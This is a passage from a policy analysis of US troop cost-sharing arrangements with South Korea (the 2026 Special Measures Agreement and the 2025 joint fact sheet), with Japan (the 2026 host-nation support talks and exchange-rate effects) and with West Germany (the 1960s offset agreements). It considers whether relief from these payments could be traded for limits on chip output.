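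Seoul also won a smaller concession, according to The Asia Business Daily's *2026 South Korea-US Military Defense Cost Sharing Agreement Reached*. SMA money had been paying for repairs to some US equipment stationed outside Korea, and the twelfth SMA limits repair funding to equipment on the peninsula. Washington had once wanted Seoul to pay for more operations elsewhere, but it gave up the repair payments it already had.

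### Who had to approve it

South Korea's National Assembly had to ratify the agreement, but the US Congress did not vote on it. The Biden administration concluded it as an executive agreement, which a president can make without submitting it to Congress. The Congressional Research Service found that the State Department cited no statute or ratified treaty as authority for the agreement, only the president's constitutional powers to command the armed forces and conduct foreign relations.

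The cost-sharing agreement with South Korea binds the United States under international law, but a president may claim the right to withdraw from it without Congress because it was made without Congress. No court ruling settles whether a president has that right. The Justice Department's lawyers have argued that presidents can withdraw even from some agreements that Congress approved, so they would presumably say the same of one that Congress never voted on.

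Leaving the agreement would not bring in money, however, because under the SOFA the United States would again have to pay. To get more from Seoul, Washington needs a written amendment, which takes effect only after both sides complete the same domestic procedures they followed for the agreement itself. In Seoul that means another vote in the National Assembly, so a South Korean president can truthfully tell Washington that he cannot raise the payment alone.

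The same asymmetry would weaken an American promise of relief, because a president could grant it and a successor could withdraw it without Congress. A South Korean government that closed production lines in return would want a stronger guarantee.

### Ten billion dollars a year

Less than two weeks after the negotiators reached their deal, Trump told an audience at the Economic Club of Chicago that if he were president, South Korea would be paying $10 billion a year. He called the country a "money machine", according to Bloomberg's *Trump Says ‘Money Machine’ Korea Should Pay More for US Troops* (2024). The figure was twice what he had demanded in 2019 and about nine times what Seoul had just agreed to pay. It was also more than double the $4.8 billion a year that the two governments together spent on the US presence between 2016 and 2019, according to GAO.

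According to The Asia Business Daily's *Trump*, Trump said the next day that in his first term he had asked for $5 billion, settled for $2 billion to begin with and planned to collect $5 billion the following year. He said Biden then overturned the arrangement. There was no such arrangement. The last US offer in 2020 was $1.3 billion, and Seoul never accepted it.

Trump was making this complaint long before he became president. *Database*, a collection of his remarks about US troops in Korea by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, begins in March 1990. In 2013 he told Fox News that the South Koreans "should be paying us for this". Because he has held this view for more than thirty years, he is likely to return to it after a concession, and a South Korean government would have to allow for that when judging a promise from him to stop asking.

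In April 2025, just after announcing a 25 percent tariff on South Korean goods, Trump tried to make troop costs part of the tariff talks. On 8 April, after a call with Han Duck-soo, then South Korea's acting president, Trump wrote on social media that they had discussed the trade surplus, tariffs, shipbuilding, gas purchases and payment for US military protection. He called negotiating these issues together "one stop shopping".

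Seoul had good reason to keep troop costs and tariffs apart. It had a signed agreement on troop costs but none on tariffs, so combining the talks would have reopened a settled issue. Trump repeated the $10 billion figure at a cabinet meeting on 8 July. South Korea's national security adviser, Wi Sung-lac, returned to Seoul from the United States the next day and said troop costs had not come up much, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Wi Sunglak After US Visit*. He said any discussion had to start from the fact that South Korea was paying 1.5 trillion won and giving a good deal of other direct and indirect support.

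At the end of July the two governments reached a tentative trade deal under which Washington would lower its tariff to 15 percent and Seoul would invest $350 billion in the United States. On 25 August Trump met Lee Jae-myung, South Korea's president since June, in Washington. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The August 2025 U.S.-South Korea Summit*, some observers expected them to discuss cost-sharing, but neither government made a public statement about it. Trump did suggest that the United States might take ownership of the land that South Korea provides free of charge for U.S. bases.

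### The joint fact sheet of November 2025

The two governments took another two and a half months to agree on a text. Trump had described the $350 billion as payable upfront, according to AsiaOne's *How has the US-South Korea relationship evolved under Trump?* (2026). Seoul planned a mix of equity, loans and guarantees instead, and said that handing over cash might upset the South Korean economy. The Korea Daily's *The Korea-U.S. fact sheet and what it means* also describes a dispute over fuel for nuclear-powered submarines. The two governments published the result in mid-November, after the presidents met for a second time, in Gyeongju, South Korea. The White House's *Joint Fact Sheet on President Donald J. Trump’s Meeting* (2025) covers both trade and security.

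South Korea promised to invest $150 billion in shipbuilding and $200 billion in other strategic sectors, including semiconductors and AI. Seoul does not have to provide more than $20 billion in any calendar year, and it can ask to change the amount or timing if the payments unsettle the won. At that rate, the $200 billion would take at least ten years. The yearly ceiling is still about 18 times the SMA payment. Much of the shipbuilding money may turn out to be loan guarantees, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-South Korea Alliance* (2026).

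In return, Washington set its general tariff on South Korean goods at 15 percent and lowered the duties on cars, car parts and timber to the same level. It also said that any tariff on medicines would not exceed 15 percent.

The promise on chips was different and included no figure. If Washington puts tariffs on semiconductors or chipmaking equipment, it intends to treat South Korea no worse than any partner that makes a later deal and has at least as large a chip trade. That probably means Taiwan, but Washington decides which partners qualify. South Korean chipmakers therefore know that a foreign rival should not get a better rate, but they do not know what the rate will be. *Iran war hinders multiple Korea-US projects* (Yi, 2026) reports that pressure over these tariffs had grown by September 2026, as had pressure to build chip plants in the United States. Chips are thus already part of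 the bargaining between the two countries, but Washington has been using that bargaining to get more chips made in the United States.

Seoul also agreed to buy $25 billion of US military equipment by 2030. Most of that was probably not new, since South Korea's arms procurement agency told Financial News that the purchases were already in the defence plan for 2025 to 2029. They include more F-35A fighters, for over 9 trillion won, and large helicopters for special forces, for 3.3 trillion won. Some contracts were under way. In the talks of 2019 and 2020, Seoul asked for credit for its arms purchases but received none in the eleventh SMA. This time it had the purchases written into a joint document.

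Lee told Trump that he planned to raise defence spending from 2.32 percent of GDP to 3.5 percent as soon as possible. Financial News calculated that South Korea would get there in 2035 if the defence budget grew by 7.7 percent a year and the economy by 3.4 percent before adjusting for inflation. The budget announced in September 2026 rises by 8.2 percent to 73.28 trillion won, or about $53.9 billion (Arthur, 2026, *South Korea supercharges defense budget to record levels*), which is consistent with that path. This money funds South Korean forces, and increasing it no longer raises the payment for American forces because the twelfth SMA dropped the link between that payment and the defence budget.

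Washington approved South Korea's construction of nuclear-powered attack submarines and promised to work with it on sources of fuel. It also supported a process leading to civilian uranium enrichment and the reprocessing of spent fuel. South Korean governments had wanted all of this for years.

### What the $33 billion counts

The fact sheet does not mention the SMA. It states that Seoul shared a plan to provide "comprehensive support" for USFK worth $33 billion, but does not specify the period or what the sum includes. The Congressional Research Service found it unclear how the sum relates to the SMA. It noted that Wi reportedly said the figure could include indirect costs such as waived taxes and fees, which SMAs have not usually covered.

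Older official accounts show how Seoul might reach such a number. South Korea's Ministry of National Defense calculated that direct and indirect support for US forces totaled about 3.4 trillion won in 2015. That total included 932 billion won paid under the SMA, as well as communications lines, wages and clothing for Korean soldiers serving in US units, and roadworks and other support for Pyeongtaek, the site of the largest US base. For 2018, the ministry counted about 2.9 trillion won, a third of it paid under the SMA.

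By a rough calculation, South Korea would provide $33 billion, which Financial News converted to 48 trillion won, in 12 to 14 years without changing anything. This assumes that support outside the SMA is still at its 2015 or 2018 level, between 1.9 and 2.5 trillion won a year. Adding the SMA payment for 2026 brings the total to 3.5 to 4 trillion won a year. If land values and fees have risen since 2018, it would take fewer years.

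The text sets 2030 as the end date for the pledge on arms but gives none for the pledge on support, so the second probably describes existing support over a longer time. To provide the money by 2030, Seoul would have to find about 9.6 trillion won a year, more than double its present support by this count.

Trump got a figure much larger than $10 billion, and Seoul kept the SMA as it was. This is discouraging for an exchange involving chips, because a government that can answer a demand by adding up what it already provides has little reason to give up chip output to have the demand withdrawn. However, the method did not end Trump's demands. AsiaOne reported in August 2026 that he was still arguing that South Korea paid too little, while Seoul replied that he should honour the existing agreement.

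### The law on troop numbers

Congress has made it harder for Trump to carry out his old threat to withdraw the troops. Section 1268 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 bars the administration from using funds to reduce the force in South Korea below about 28,500. The bar lifts 60 days after the defence secretary certifies to Congress that a cut serves US national security and that he has consulted allies, including South Korea and Japan. He must also submit an analysis of the cut's effect on all three countries' security.

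Congress has tightened and loosened this rule several times:

- for fiscal 2019 it set a floor of 22,000 troops;
- for 2020 and 2021 it raised the floor to 28,500, with a wait of 90 days after certification;
- from 2022 to 2025, mostly under Biden, it only expressed the view that the force should stay at 28,500;
- for 2026 it restored a binding floor, with the shorter wait.

The law delays a withdrawal but does not forbid one. The president can dismiss the official who must certify the cut, so a determined president could get the certification and proceed after two months. Political opposition may deter a president more than the procedure does. In 1977 President Carter planned to withdraw roughly 15,000 ground troops over about three years, but Congress and others objected, and by July 1979 the White House had given up the plan.

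In the spring of 2025 the administration was reportedly considering moving about 4,500 troops out of South Korea, though the Pentagon denied this. That November the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, agreed with his South Korean counterpart to maintain the force. The law covers the number of troops in the country but does not oblige the United States to train with South Korea.

### Exercises and Iran

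On 16 August 2026, Trump ordered the Pentagon to cut back Ulchi Freedom Shield, one of the allies' two large annual exercises, a day before it was due to start. The eleven-day exercise simulates a war in Korea, normally with field training alongside, and about 18,000 South Korean soldiers were to take part. According to ABC News' *Drills cut by Trump are central to the US-South Korea alliance* (2026), an Associated Press report, Trump justified the cut by citing his good relationship with the North Korean leader, Kim Jong Un, and South Korea's refusal to join the US war against Iran. He also complained about the cost of the exercise, much of which he said the United States was paying.

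The twelfth SMA fixes what South Korea pays but does not cover joint exercises, so a US president can still reduce what US forces do there. Yang Uk, an analyst at the Asan Institute for Policy Studies in Seoul, expected the United States to keep the simulation and cancel some expensive field training. He warned that commanders change regularly, so after a year without drills the new ones would not know the procedures.

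The order also weakened an advantage Seoul had in 2020, when Washington needed the furloughed base workers back in time for the August exercises. A president who would rather not hold the exercises has less reason to end a furlough quickly.

In a Fox News interview at the end of August, Trump again raised Iran, saying that he had asked South Korea to help "just a little bit" and that Seoul had replied, "We'd rather not." He said the United States should "remember this stuff". He also said there were 40,000 US troops in South Korea, a figure that *Trump says US should ‘remember’ S. Korea’s response to Iran help request* (Lee, 2026) corrected to about 28,500. A week later, South Korean President Lee said he had decided nothing about sending troops, while Washington said it was still waiting for South Korea to commit resources.

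In January 2020 Seoul sent a destroyer towards the Strait of Hormuz and received no visible reduction in its cost-sharing payments. In 2026 it held back from sending help and lost part of a joint exercise. Two cases do not prove much, and the second request was for help in a war, but they suggest that Washington punishes a refusal more readily than it rewards a contribution. A South Korean government considering a limit on chip output would have to ask whether the limit would win cost-sharing relief or only avert another penalty.

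### Investment delays and the security talks

The National Assembly was also slow to approve the investment deal in the fact sheet, and in January 2026 Trump threatened to restore the 25 percent tariff because of the delay. On 2 June, Allison Hooker, the US under secretary of state for political affairs, met Vice Foreign Minister Park Yoon-joo in Seoul to open formal talks on carrying out the agreements. *S. Korea, US align on nuclear submarines* (Park, 2026) reported a shared understanding about the future submarines.

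Progress stopped there, and by September the negotiators on the $200 billion package were arguing over whether its projects could make money. The disputed projects included nuclear reactors and energy schemes (Lee, 2026, *Korea-US $200 bil. investment talks hit last-stage hurdles over 'commercial viability'*). President Lee said some provisions were hard to accept. He and Trump met for half an hour in New York on 22 September and welcomed "significant progress". Even so, Seoul had only begun to decide which risks its taxpayers should carry, according to *US midterm clock raises stakes for South Korea’s $200 billion investment talks* (Lee, 2026).

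Ji (2026), in *Seoul’s deal with Trump now hinges on two powers in Washington*, points out that none of the fact sheet's commitments is legally conditional on another. But South Korea's National Security Office acknowledged that the slow investment projects had held up discussions on security cooperation, which had effectively stalled since the first meeting in June.

South Korea's nuclear submarine project shows how this hurts Seoul. In early November 2026, its procurement agency approved a plan to start the project in 2027 and deploy the first boat in the late 2030s. *Korea's nuclear submarine project faces hurdles despite key approval* (Bahk, 2026) reported that South Korea still had no US reactor fuel for it and that the two countries had held only one consultation at vice-ministerial level. The Democrats' victory in that month's midterm elections may slow the project further, because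 the fuel arrangement now faces closer scrutiny in Congress.

This is issue linkage in practice, though nobody wrote it into the agreement. Washington moved slowly on something Seoul wanted while the money was late. This is evidence that the United States can use security favours to press South Korea on economic matters, as an exchange for chip limits would require. Linking issues also carries a risk. If the fact sheet had included a limit on chip output, a dispute over a gas pipeline could have delayed that too.

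### The SMA in December 2026

Neither government has announced a renegotiation of the SMA. Cronin (2026), in *Trump sees South Korea as a dependency, not indispensable partner*, published on 1 December, lists the past year's quarrels, including the January tariff threat, Iran, a proposed gas pipeline in Alaska, the treatment of US companies and a further round of tariffs that Washington is preparing. Troop payments are not on the list. Cronin agrees with Trump that allies should carry more of the burden, but thinks using South Korea's need for protection to extract economic concessions endangers the industrial cooperation both countries want.

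The agreement held for reasons that may not apply everywhere. Seoul signed before Trump returned, the text does not let Washington raise the payment on its own, and Trump had larger sums to pursue. Raising the SMA payment to $10 billion a year would have brought in an extra $8.9 billion annually, whereas the investment pledge allows up to $20 billion a year. Washington obtained that pledge by threatening a tariff that it could impose at once.

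The timing also favours Seoul. Trump's term ends in January 2029, almost two years before the SMA expires, so he does not have to negotiate its successor. A promise from him not to ask for more would last about two years, and Seoul already has the right to refuse such a demand. The promise would have some value if Seoul feared that he would use tariffs or another cut in exercises to force the agreement open, but he could still use both for other purposes. South Korea has pledged $350 billion for lower tariffs and has spent months waiting for submarine fuel. A US negotiator who wanted a limit on Korean memory chips would probably get further by offering lower tariffs or the fuel.

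## Japan: from voluntary support in 1978 to the 2026 demand to triple it

The United States wants Japan to pay more than 3 trillion yen (about $19 billion) over the five years from April 2027 towards the US forces it hosts. That is roughly three times the current amount, and Tokyo is considering paying about half of what Washington wants. South Korea can answer such demands by pointing to an agreement that runs until the end of 2030. Japan's agreement expires on 31 March 2027, when Trump will still have almost two years in office, so relief from these demands is currently worth more to Tokyo than to Seoul.

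### Paying for American troops before 1978

Japan's payments began during the Allied occupation after 1945. Ono (2026) recounts in *Thinking about the Cost of US Forces in Japan*, a commentary for the Defence Ministry's research institute, that the central bank first advanced the money and the government then budgeted for barracks, housing and the wages of Japanese staff. In fiscal 1947 these costs were 30 percent of the main government budget and 5 percent of national output. The two governments later split the costs equally, and Japan kept paying half after it regained its sovereignty in April 1952.

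Those payments ended in 1960, when the two countries revised their security treaty. Washington gave up most of the money in exchange for Japan's agreement to strengthen its own forces. Ono explains that the United States was then so rich that it preferred a stronger Japan to a contribution. Washington has therefore dropped a claim for troop money before in return for something else it wanted. But stronger forces were also useful to Japan, whereas a limit on chip output would reduce its sales.

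By the 1970s Japan was much richer. Its wages and prices were rising fast, which made the bases expensive to run, and Americans were calling on Japan to pay more, according to a chronology by the City of Kawasaki. In fiscal 1978, Japan began paying some of the costs of employing Japanese base workers. The government presented this as voluntary, although Ono notes that Washington had asked for it.

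### From 6 billion yen to 276 billion

Japan began building facilities for US forces in fiscal 1979. It could treat these, and the welfare costs of base workers, as within the status of forces agreement. Most of the workers' pay fell outside it, so the two governments signed the first Special Measures Agreement (SMA) in 1987 to cover allowances. A new SMA in 1991 added basic pay and utilities. The table uses budget figures from Japan's Ministry of Defense.

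| Fiscal year | Total, billions of yen | Under SMAs | Buildings and facilities | Other costs of base workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 6.2 | none | none | 6.2 |
| 1987 | 109.6 | 16.5 | 73.5 | 19.6 |
| 1991 | 177.6 | 59.1 | 95.7 | 22.7 |
| 1999 | 275.6 | 154.3 | 93.4 | 28.0 |
| 2014 | 184.8 | 137.4 | 21.3 | 26.2 |
| 2021 | 201.7 | 153.8 | 21.8 | 26.1 |
| 2026 | 219.1 | 157.7 | 32.9 | 28.6 |

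Spending peaked at 1.35 trillion yen in the five years from fiscal 1996 to 2000. It fell by a third between 1999 and 2014. Nearly four-fifths of that fall came from construction, while payments under the SMAs, which are mostly wages, fell by only 11 percent. Base worker costs make up 77 percent of the fiscal 2026 budget. Construction is the part Tokyo can most easily cut or expand.

Japan can argue that it already pays more than its share. Ono cites a Pentagon comparison based on 2002 data in which Japan paid $4.4 billion, or 74.5 percent of the cost of hosting US forces. South Korea's share was 40 percent and Germany's 32.6 percent. GAO's later figure for Japan was about 38 percent, but it includes the pay of American military personnel.

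### The first demand and the one-year extension

In November 2019 the Japanese news agency Jiji Press reported that Washington wanted about $8 billion a year in host-nation support from fiscal 2021. Jiji Press' *U.S. Seeks 4.5-Fold Jump in Japan's Host-Nation Support* (2019) predicted strong opposition in Tokyo. John Bolton's memoir later gave the same figure. Stars and Stripes reported that Taro Kono, then Japan's defence minister, denied that Washington had asked for a fivefold increase. Jiji has more recently described the original demand as fourfold.

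In March 2020 the newspaper Sankei reported that Tokyo would refuse a large increase and would base its strategy on whether Trump was likely to win a second term. In *Japan to Reject US Demand for Significant Increase in Military Base Cost-Sharing*, Jeong relayed the report to South Korean readers, whose own government faced a similar US demand at the time.

After Trump lost, Japan and the United States extended the SMA by a year, to March 2022, with its terms almost unchanged. According to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Japan would keep paying for the same number of workers and 61 percent of utilities. The total for fiscal 2021 was 201.7 billion yen, or $1.90 billion at the rate used by Japan Today, up 1.2 percent from the year before.

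The Biden administration then negotiated a five-year agreement averaging 211 billion yen a year. Kobe Shimbun's *Okinawa and US Military Expenses* (2021), an editorial in a regional newspaper, put the increase over fiscal 2021 at almost 10 billion yen, or $86 million. Jiji's figures imply that the 2019 demand was for an increase of about $6.2 billion a year, so Japan conceded roughly 1.4 percent of it. South Korea's first increase in 2021 was about 3 percent of what Trump had demanded. Japan's agreement did not lapse, so Tokyo also avoided the kind of disruption Seoul suffered when its own expired.

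### What the current agreement added

The current SMA runs from April 2022 to March 2027. The two governments planned for Japan to spend 1,055.1 billion yen over the five years, including construction and other support outside the SMA. With the agreement, Tokyo renamed the "sympathy budget" the "alliance resilience budget", according to the Defence Ministry's *Substantive Agreement on the Costs of Stationing US Forces in Japan* (2021).

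The spending changed too. The foreign ministry's summary, *Special Agreement on the Costs of Stationing US Forces in Japan*, lists the main terms:

- Japan pays up to 20 billion yen over five years for training equipment, a new category, which must also help Japanese and American forces work together;
- it spends up to 164.1 billion yen on facilities, giving priority to projects that make the bases readier for war and better able to withstand an attack;
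- its share of utility costs falls from about 61 percent to 35 percent;
- its payments for moving US training elsewhere can cover exercises in Alaska.

Over five years, Japan agreed to spend about 55 billion yen more on facilities and 20 billion yen more on training equipment than it would have at the fiscal 2021 level, and about 28 billion yen less on utilities. This raised the total by 47 billion yen. Tokyo accepted the higher total but shifted money from US forces' electricity and water bills to spending that would help defend Japan.

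Wage increases have since raised the cost above the plan. The agreement fixes the number of workers whose pay Japan covers, but the amount Japan pays follows public-sector pay awards. Japan's budgets for the five years total 1,075.7 billion yen, about 2 percent more than originally planned.

### The talks of 2026

Officials held preliminary talks on 9 July 2026. Later that month a US delegation led by Heide Fulton of the State Department met foreign and defence ministry officials in Tokyo. In Jiji Press' *Japan, U.S. Begin Working-Level Talks on Host Nation Support* (2026), people familiar with the talks said Washington wanted Japan to pay more to protect its bases, improve facilities and secure Japanese workers. Tokyo, which feared another very large demand, planned to centre its own proposal on base protection.

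After further rounds of talks in both countries in October, Kyodo reported on 12 November that Washington wanted more than 3 trillion yen over five years. The report, carried by Japan Today as *U.S. demands Japan triple troop-hosting costs to ¥3 tril over 5 years*, quotes a diplomatic source who called this "difficult to accept" but thought Japan could pay around 1.5 trillion. Even 1.5 trillion yen would be 11 percent above the record set in fiscal 1996–2000, without adjusting for inflation.

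Part of the increase would pay for protecting bases against attack. Tokyo is considering moving some functions underground and strengthening buildings against explosions and electromagnetic attack. *US Military "Protection Fee" to Triple* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site Chinaqw that also drew on Kyodo, adds that Japan might spread facilities out to limit the damage from a single strike. It says negotiators have discussed both a new category in the SMA and a wider range of construction under the status of forces agreement.

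Both sides want this work, so they may agree on it more easily than on a general payment. As with most host-nation support, much of the money would probably stay in Japan, and the protected bases would help defend the country. If Washington excused Japan from this part of the increase, Tokyo would save money, but the bases would stay vulnerable.

In late November, the Japanese business newspaper Nikkei reported a higher demand of more than 4 trillion yen, according to Gordeev's *Washington Demands That Tokyo Triple Spending on US Bases* (2026). That is about 3.8 times the current total rather than triple. Nikkei may have counted costs outside the present budget, or Washington may have raised its demand. Argumenty i Fakty's *Nikkei* (2026), another Russian account, says Tokyo was willing to revise the terms and fund base improvements, some of them underground. The lower figure of about 3 trillion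 yen has better support, because Kyodo, Jiji and the newspaper Asahi all reported it or an equivalent tripling, and Jiji was still reporting it on 1 December.

### How much of the increase is the exchange rate

If Washington wants 3 trillion yen over five years, that is 600 billion a year, or 389 billion more than the present average of 211 billion. Tokyo's figure is 300 billion a year, an increase of 89 billion, which would meet about 23 percent of the increase demanded. If Washington wants 4 trillion, the share falls to 15 percent.

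Tokyo's figure is barely an increase in dollars, because the yen has fallen. A dollar was worth about 116 yen when the two governments settled the current agreement in December 2021, according to the conversions in Kobe Shimbun, and about 160 yen by November 2026, according to *The United States Asks Japan to Pay Three Times as Much for US Forces* (Zhang, 2026).

| Annual average | Billions of yen | Yen to the dollar | Billions of dollars |
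|---|---|---|---|
| Current agreement | 211 | 116 | 1.82 |
| Tokyo's figure | 300 | 160 | 1.88 |
| Washington's demand | 600 | 160 | 3.75 |

Japan would have to pay 291 billion yen a year to give Washington as many dollars as it did in 2021. About 80 billion of the 89 billion yen increase, or 90 percent, would therefore only offset the weaker yen. The remaining 9 billion yen is worth about $56 million, or 3 percent of the increase Washington demands in dollars. Measured in dollars, Washington is asking Japan to double its payment rather than triple it.

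The result depends on the starting exchange rate. *U.S. Seen Demanding Tripling of Japan's Host Nation Support* (2026) cites a source who told Jiji that exchange rates alone would raise the amount to about 1.5 times its previous level. That implies a starting rate of about 107 yen to the dollar, close to the rate when the two governments agreed the one-year extension. From that rate, Tokyo's figure would not keep up with the change in exchange rates.

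This adjustment calls for caution because Japan spends most of the money on workers paid in yen, whose wages do not rise automatically when the dollar does. A weaker yen also makes local purchases by US forces cheaper for Washington. The exchange rate matters for imported equipment and fuel, and for an American official comparing totals in dollars, but Japanese taxpayers would pay 42 percent more yen. Jiji reports that Tokyo's estimate also allows for rising prices, which would account for some of that increase.

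If the two governments settled at Tokyo's figure, Japan would pay 300 billion yen (about $1.9 billion) a year less than Washington has asked for. That is the most Washington could offer Japan by dropping the rest of its demand, and the offer would be worth less if the two sides were likely to compromise anyway. Ifeng's *Japan Plans to Pay 89 Billion Yen More a Year* (2026), a Chinese account of Asahi's reporting, quotes a person involved in relations between the two countries who expected them to look for a middle figure.

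### Less room to wait

Tokyo and Washington want an agreement by the end of the year, three months before the current one expires. They had not announced one by early December. On 1 December Jiji reported that US defence secretary Pete Hegseth's visit to Japan, planned for the following week, was likely to be postponed. *Japan-U.S. Defense Ministers' Meeting to Be Postponed* (2026) links the likely delay partly to an 11 December deadline for US government funding and does not blame the dispute over troop costs.

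*US demand of troop funding exposes Tokyo's anxiety* (Da, 2026), a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, argues that Japan cannot repeat its 2020 tactic because no new president is about to take over. Chinese state media have an interest in making the alliance look strained, but the dates support this argument. Another one-year extension would last only until March 2028, when Trump will still be in office. Japan would need two extensions to reach a new administration, and Washington would have to agree to both.

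If the agreement lapsed, Washington would have to take over Japan's SMA payments, which total 157.7 billion yen (about $1 billion) in fiscal 2026. This gives Tokyo some protection against an extreme demand. But Washington could respond in other ways, as it has with South Korea, and Da notes that Japan also faces possible new US tariffs.

Japanese officials also worry about losing US troops. The war with Iran has raised fears that the United States will give less attention to Asia, and many in the government think they may have to spend more to keep it engaged. One person connected with the defence ministry told Asahi that Japan would be in trouble if US forces left. In South Korea, by contrast, more than half the respondents in one 2019 poll favoured fewer US troops if the cost-sharing talks failed. A government more afraid of a withdrawal would value cost-sharing relief more, especially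 if it came with a commitment on troop numbers.

### Opposition in Japan

The Japanese Communist Party wants the government to refuse the American demand. Its policy chief, Taku Yamazoe, called it unjust at a press conference on 13 November, according to *US Demands Tripling of "Sympathy Budget"* (2026) in the party newspaper, Akahata. An editorial five days later, *Increase in "Sympathy" for US Forces* (2026), also objected to Tokyo's lower figure. Akahata argues that the payments violate the status of forces agreement and that Japan should abolish them.

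Criticism has come from newspapers as well as the Communists. In March 2019, when American media reported Trump's "cost plus 50 percent" formula, Asahi Shimbun's *America's Plan for Sharing the Expenses of Its Troops Snubs Its Allies* (2019) said such an "unreasonable request" would damage the alliance. The following year, the headline of Mainichi Shimbun's *Expenses for US Forces Stationed in Japan* (2020) called the existing burden excessive. Japan was then paying about 200 billion yen a year, a third of what Washington now wants.

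The government is divided too. Da writes that some in the Defence Ministry defend the payments because they benefit Japanese base workers and construction companies, while others think Japan already pays its fair share. Someone in the prime minister's office told Asahi that an increase was necessary but could not go beyond what the public would accept. A promise of relief could spare Prime Minister Takaichi an unpopular vote in parliament, but she would face a different fight if she had to ask chip-equipment makers to give up sales in return.

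### Paying more for troops to avoid the 3.5 percent target

The troop payments are a smaller demand on Japan's budget than the Trump administration's call for allies to spend 3.5 percent of GDP on defence. *Responding to Trump's Demand, Japan Prepares to Raise Defence Spending from Fiscal 2027* (Hung, 2026) cites a Nikkei calculation that Japan would have to spend about 15 trillion yen more a year to reach that level. Tokyo has considered counting more of its existing spending as a contribution to security, including spending on fishing ports and some university research. South Korea took a similar approach when it gave Trump a figure of $33 billion for its support to US forces.

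In October Asahi reported that Tokyo might leave the 3.5 percent target out of the three national security documents it is revising this year. *For Budget Reasons, Japan May Put Off Writing 3.5 Percent of GDP into Its Security Documents* (Hung, 2026) explains that reaching the target would take total defence spending above 20 trillion yen a year and make tax increases unavoidable, at a time when the government wants to cut the consumption tax on food. Some officials thought Washington cared more about Japan's long-term military strength and might not insist on the number.

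Asahi connected the two demands in a report on 13 November. According to *US Pressure Puts Japan's Government in a Dilemma* (Liu, 2026), a Chinese translation of the report, people in the Japanese government hoped that higher payments for US troops would make Washington more understanding about the missing 3.5 percent target. They hoped this because the troop payments are much smaller than the increase in defence spending that Washington wants.

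Tokyo's proposed increase of 89 billion yen a year is about 0.6 percent of the extra 15 trillion yen that the defence target would require. Paying everything Washington wants for the troops would bring the increase to 389 billion yen, or 2.6 percent. Such an exchange would favour Japan so heavily that it is hard to see why Washington would accept it, unless the administration cares more about announcing a large payment for its own forces than about Japan's military budget.

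Tokyo seems to have considered the opposite exchange a few months earlier. In August, people familiar with the talks told Jiji that US officials expected Japan to cite its plans for higher defence spending to argue for limiting host-nation support. By November, Japanese officials hoped that host-nation support would make up for lower defence spending. They evidently see the two as related and are prepared to offer whichever costs less.

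So far Washington has kept asking for both. AsiaOne's *Japan eyeing $451b five-year defence plan, below military's wishes, Asahi reports* (2026) says the government is considering spending 56.3 trillion yen on defence over the five years from fiscal 2027. The finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, responded that Japan should base spending on its needs rather than on a preset target. On 2 December a Pentagon official pressed Tokyo to spend more and warned it not to "fall behind", according to *Pentagon Official Calls for Higher Japan Defense Spending* (2026). Asahi's report is good evidence that Japanese officials want to make this trade, but there is no sign that Washington has agreed to it.

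Japanese officials want to pay more for troops so that they can avoid a more expensive US demand. In a chip deal, Washington would instead excuse Japan from the troop payments in return for a limit on an important industry. Tokyo would save money on the demand its officials regard as cheaper, but lose a payment they had hoped to offer to avoid the other. A US offer to relax the 3.5 percent target would probably interest Japan more, since it could spare the government a tax increase.

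## West Germany, 1961 to 1976: troop costs offset by purchases and a pledge on gold

In 1967 the United States stopped requiring West Germany to buy enough American weapons to cover the cost of the US troops stationed there. In return, West Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, bought US government bonds and promised in writing not to exchange its dollars for American gold. Washington accepted economic restraint from a host country in place of payment, and it would have to do the same in a bargain over chips.

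### How troop spending threatened American gold

Under the Bretton Woods system, which Western governments agreed to in 1944, currencies had fixed exchange rates against the dollar. Foreign central banks could exchange their dollars for gold from the US Treasury at $35 an ounce.

US forces in Germany needed marks for rent, wages and supplies, and bought them with dollars. Many of those dollars ended up at the Bundesbank, which had to buy dollars to hold the exchange rate. That rate undervalued the mark (Gyourko 2020), so the Bundesbank often had to buy large amounts. It could then keep the dollars or ask Washington for gold.

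American reserves were already shrinking. *The Embarrassment of Strength* (Schmidt, 2003) reports that the United States held half of the world's monetary reserves in 1950 ($24.5 billion) but only 22 percent in 1965 ($14.5 billion). By then West Germany had $6.3 billion. France was converting its dollars into gold, and Washington feared that other countries would do the same.

US officials argued that West Germany was profiting from its own protection. Bonn replied that troops were only one item in the balance of payments and that the United States sold more to West Germany than it bought. German taxpayers were also paying for barracks and training grounds. West Germany had not been obliged to pay for allied troops since joining NATO, and it resented that Washington expected such compensation from no other member.

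The United States demanded something different from West Germany than it does from South Korea and Japan. It was willing to keep paying for its troops if the dollars they spent came back, so West Germany could meet the demand by buying American goods.

### Weapons in exchange for dollars

In October 1961 the US and West German defence ministries made the first offset agreement, named after the German defence minister, Franz Josef Strauss, and the US deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric. West Germany would buy American weapons to balance what US forces spent there. Each of the first three agreements covered about two years and was worth roughly $1.3 billion to $1.4 billion.

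At first this suited both sides. West Germany was building up its army, largely with American equipment, and the orders kept US arms factories busy. The two defence ministries treated the accord as a technical matter, and the German finance ministry was not told about it. The officials selling the weapons bypassed the US embassy in Bonn, according to the historian Hubert Zimmermann. *Money and Security* recounts that in August 1962 embassy staff admitted they could no longer keep up with the deals, saying they had "neither the manpower nor the money."

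Over time, the United States tied its troop numbers more firmly to German financial help. In February 1961 President Kennedy told the German foreign minister that US troops would stay whether or not Germany helped with the balance of payments. By the end of 1963 he had decided to warn Bonn that he would have to reduce them unless Germany kept covering their full foreign-exchange cost. Washington publicly denied this condition because it did not want to appear to be selling protection. In *Money and Security*, Zimmermann (2002) nevertheless describes the pattern as trading "Money for Security".

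By the mid-1960s, West Germany was paying for more weapons than its army needed, and paying faster than American industry could deliver them. The excess payments accumulated in accounts at the US Treasury while Bonn struggled to balance its budget. At a cabinet meeting in March 1966, ministers and Bundesbank officials concluded that they could not honour the agreement for 1965–1967 without a supplementary budget, according to *Money and Security*.

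### Erhard asks for relief

On 5 July 1966 Chancellor Ludwig Erhard asked President Johnson to count payments other than weapons purchases towards the offset and not to tie troop numbers to it. That summer the US embassy called the offset agreement the greatest single source of friction with the Germans (Office of the Historian, *Telegram From the Embassy in Germany to the Department of State*).

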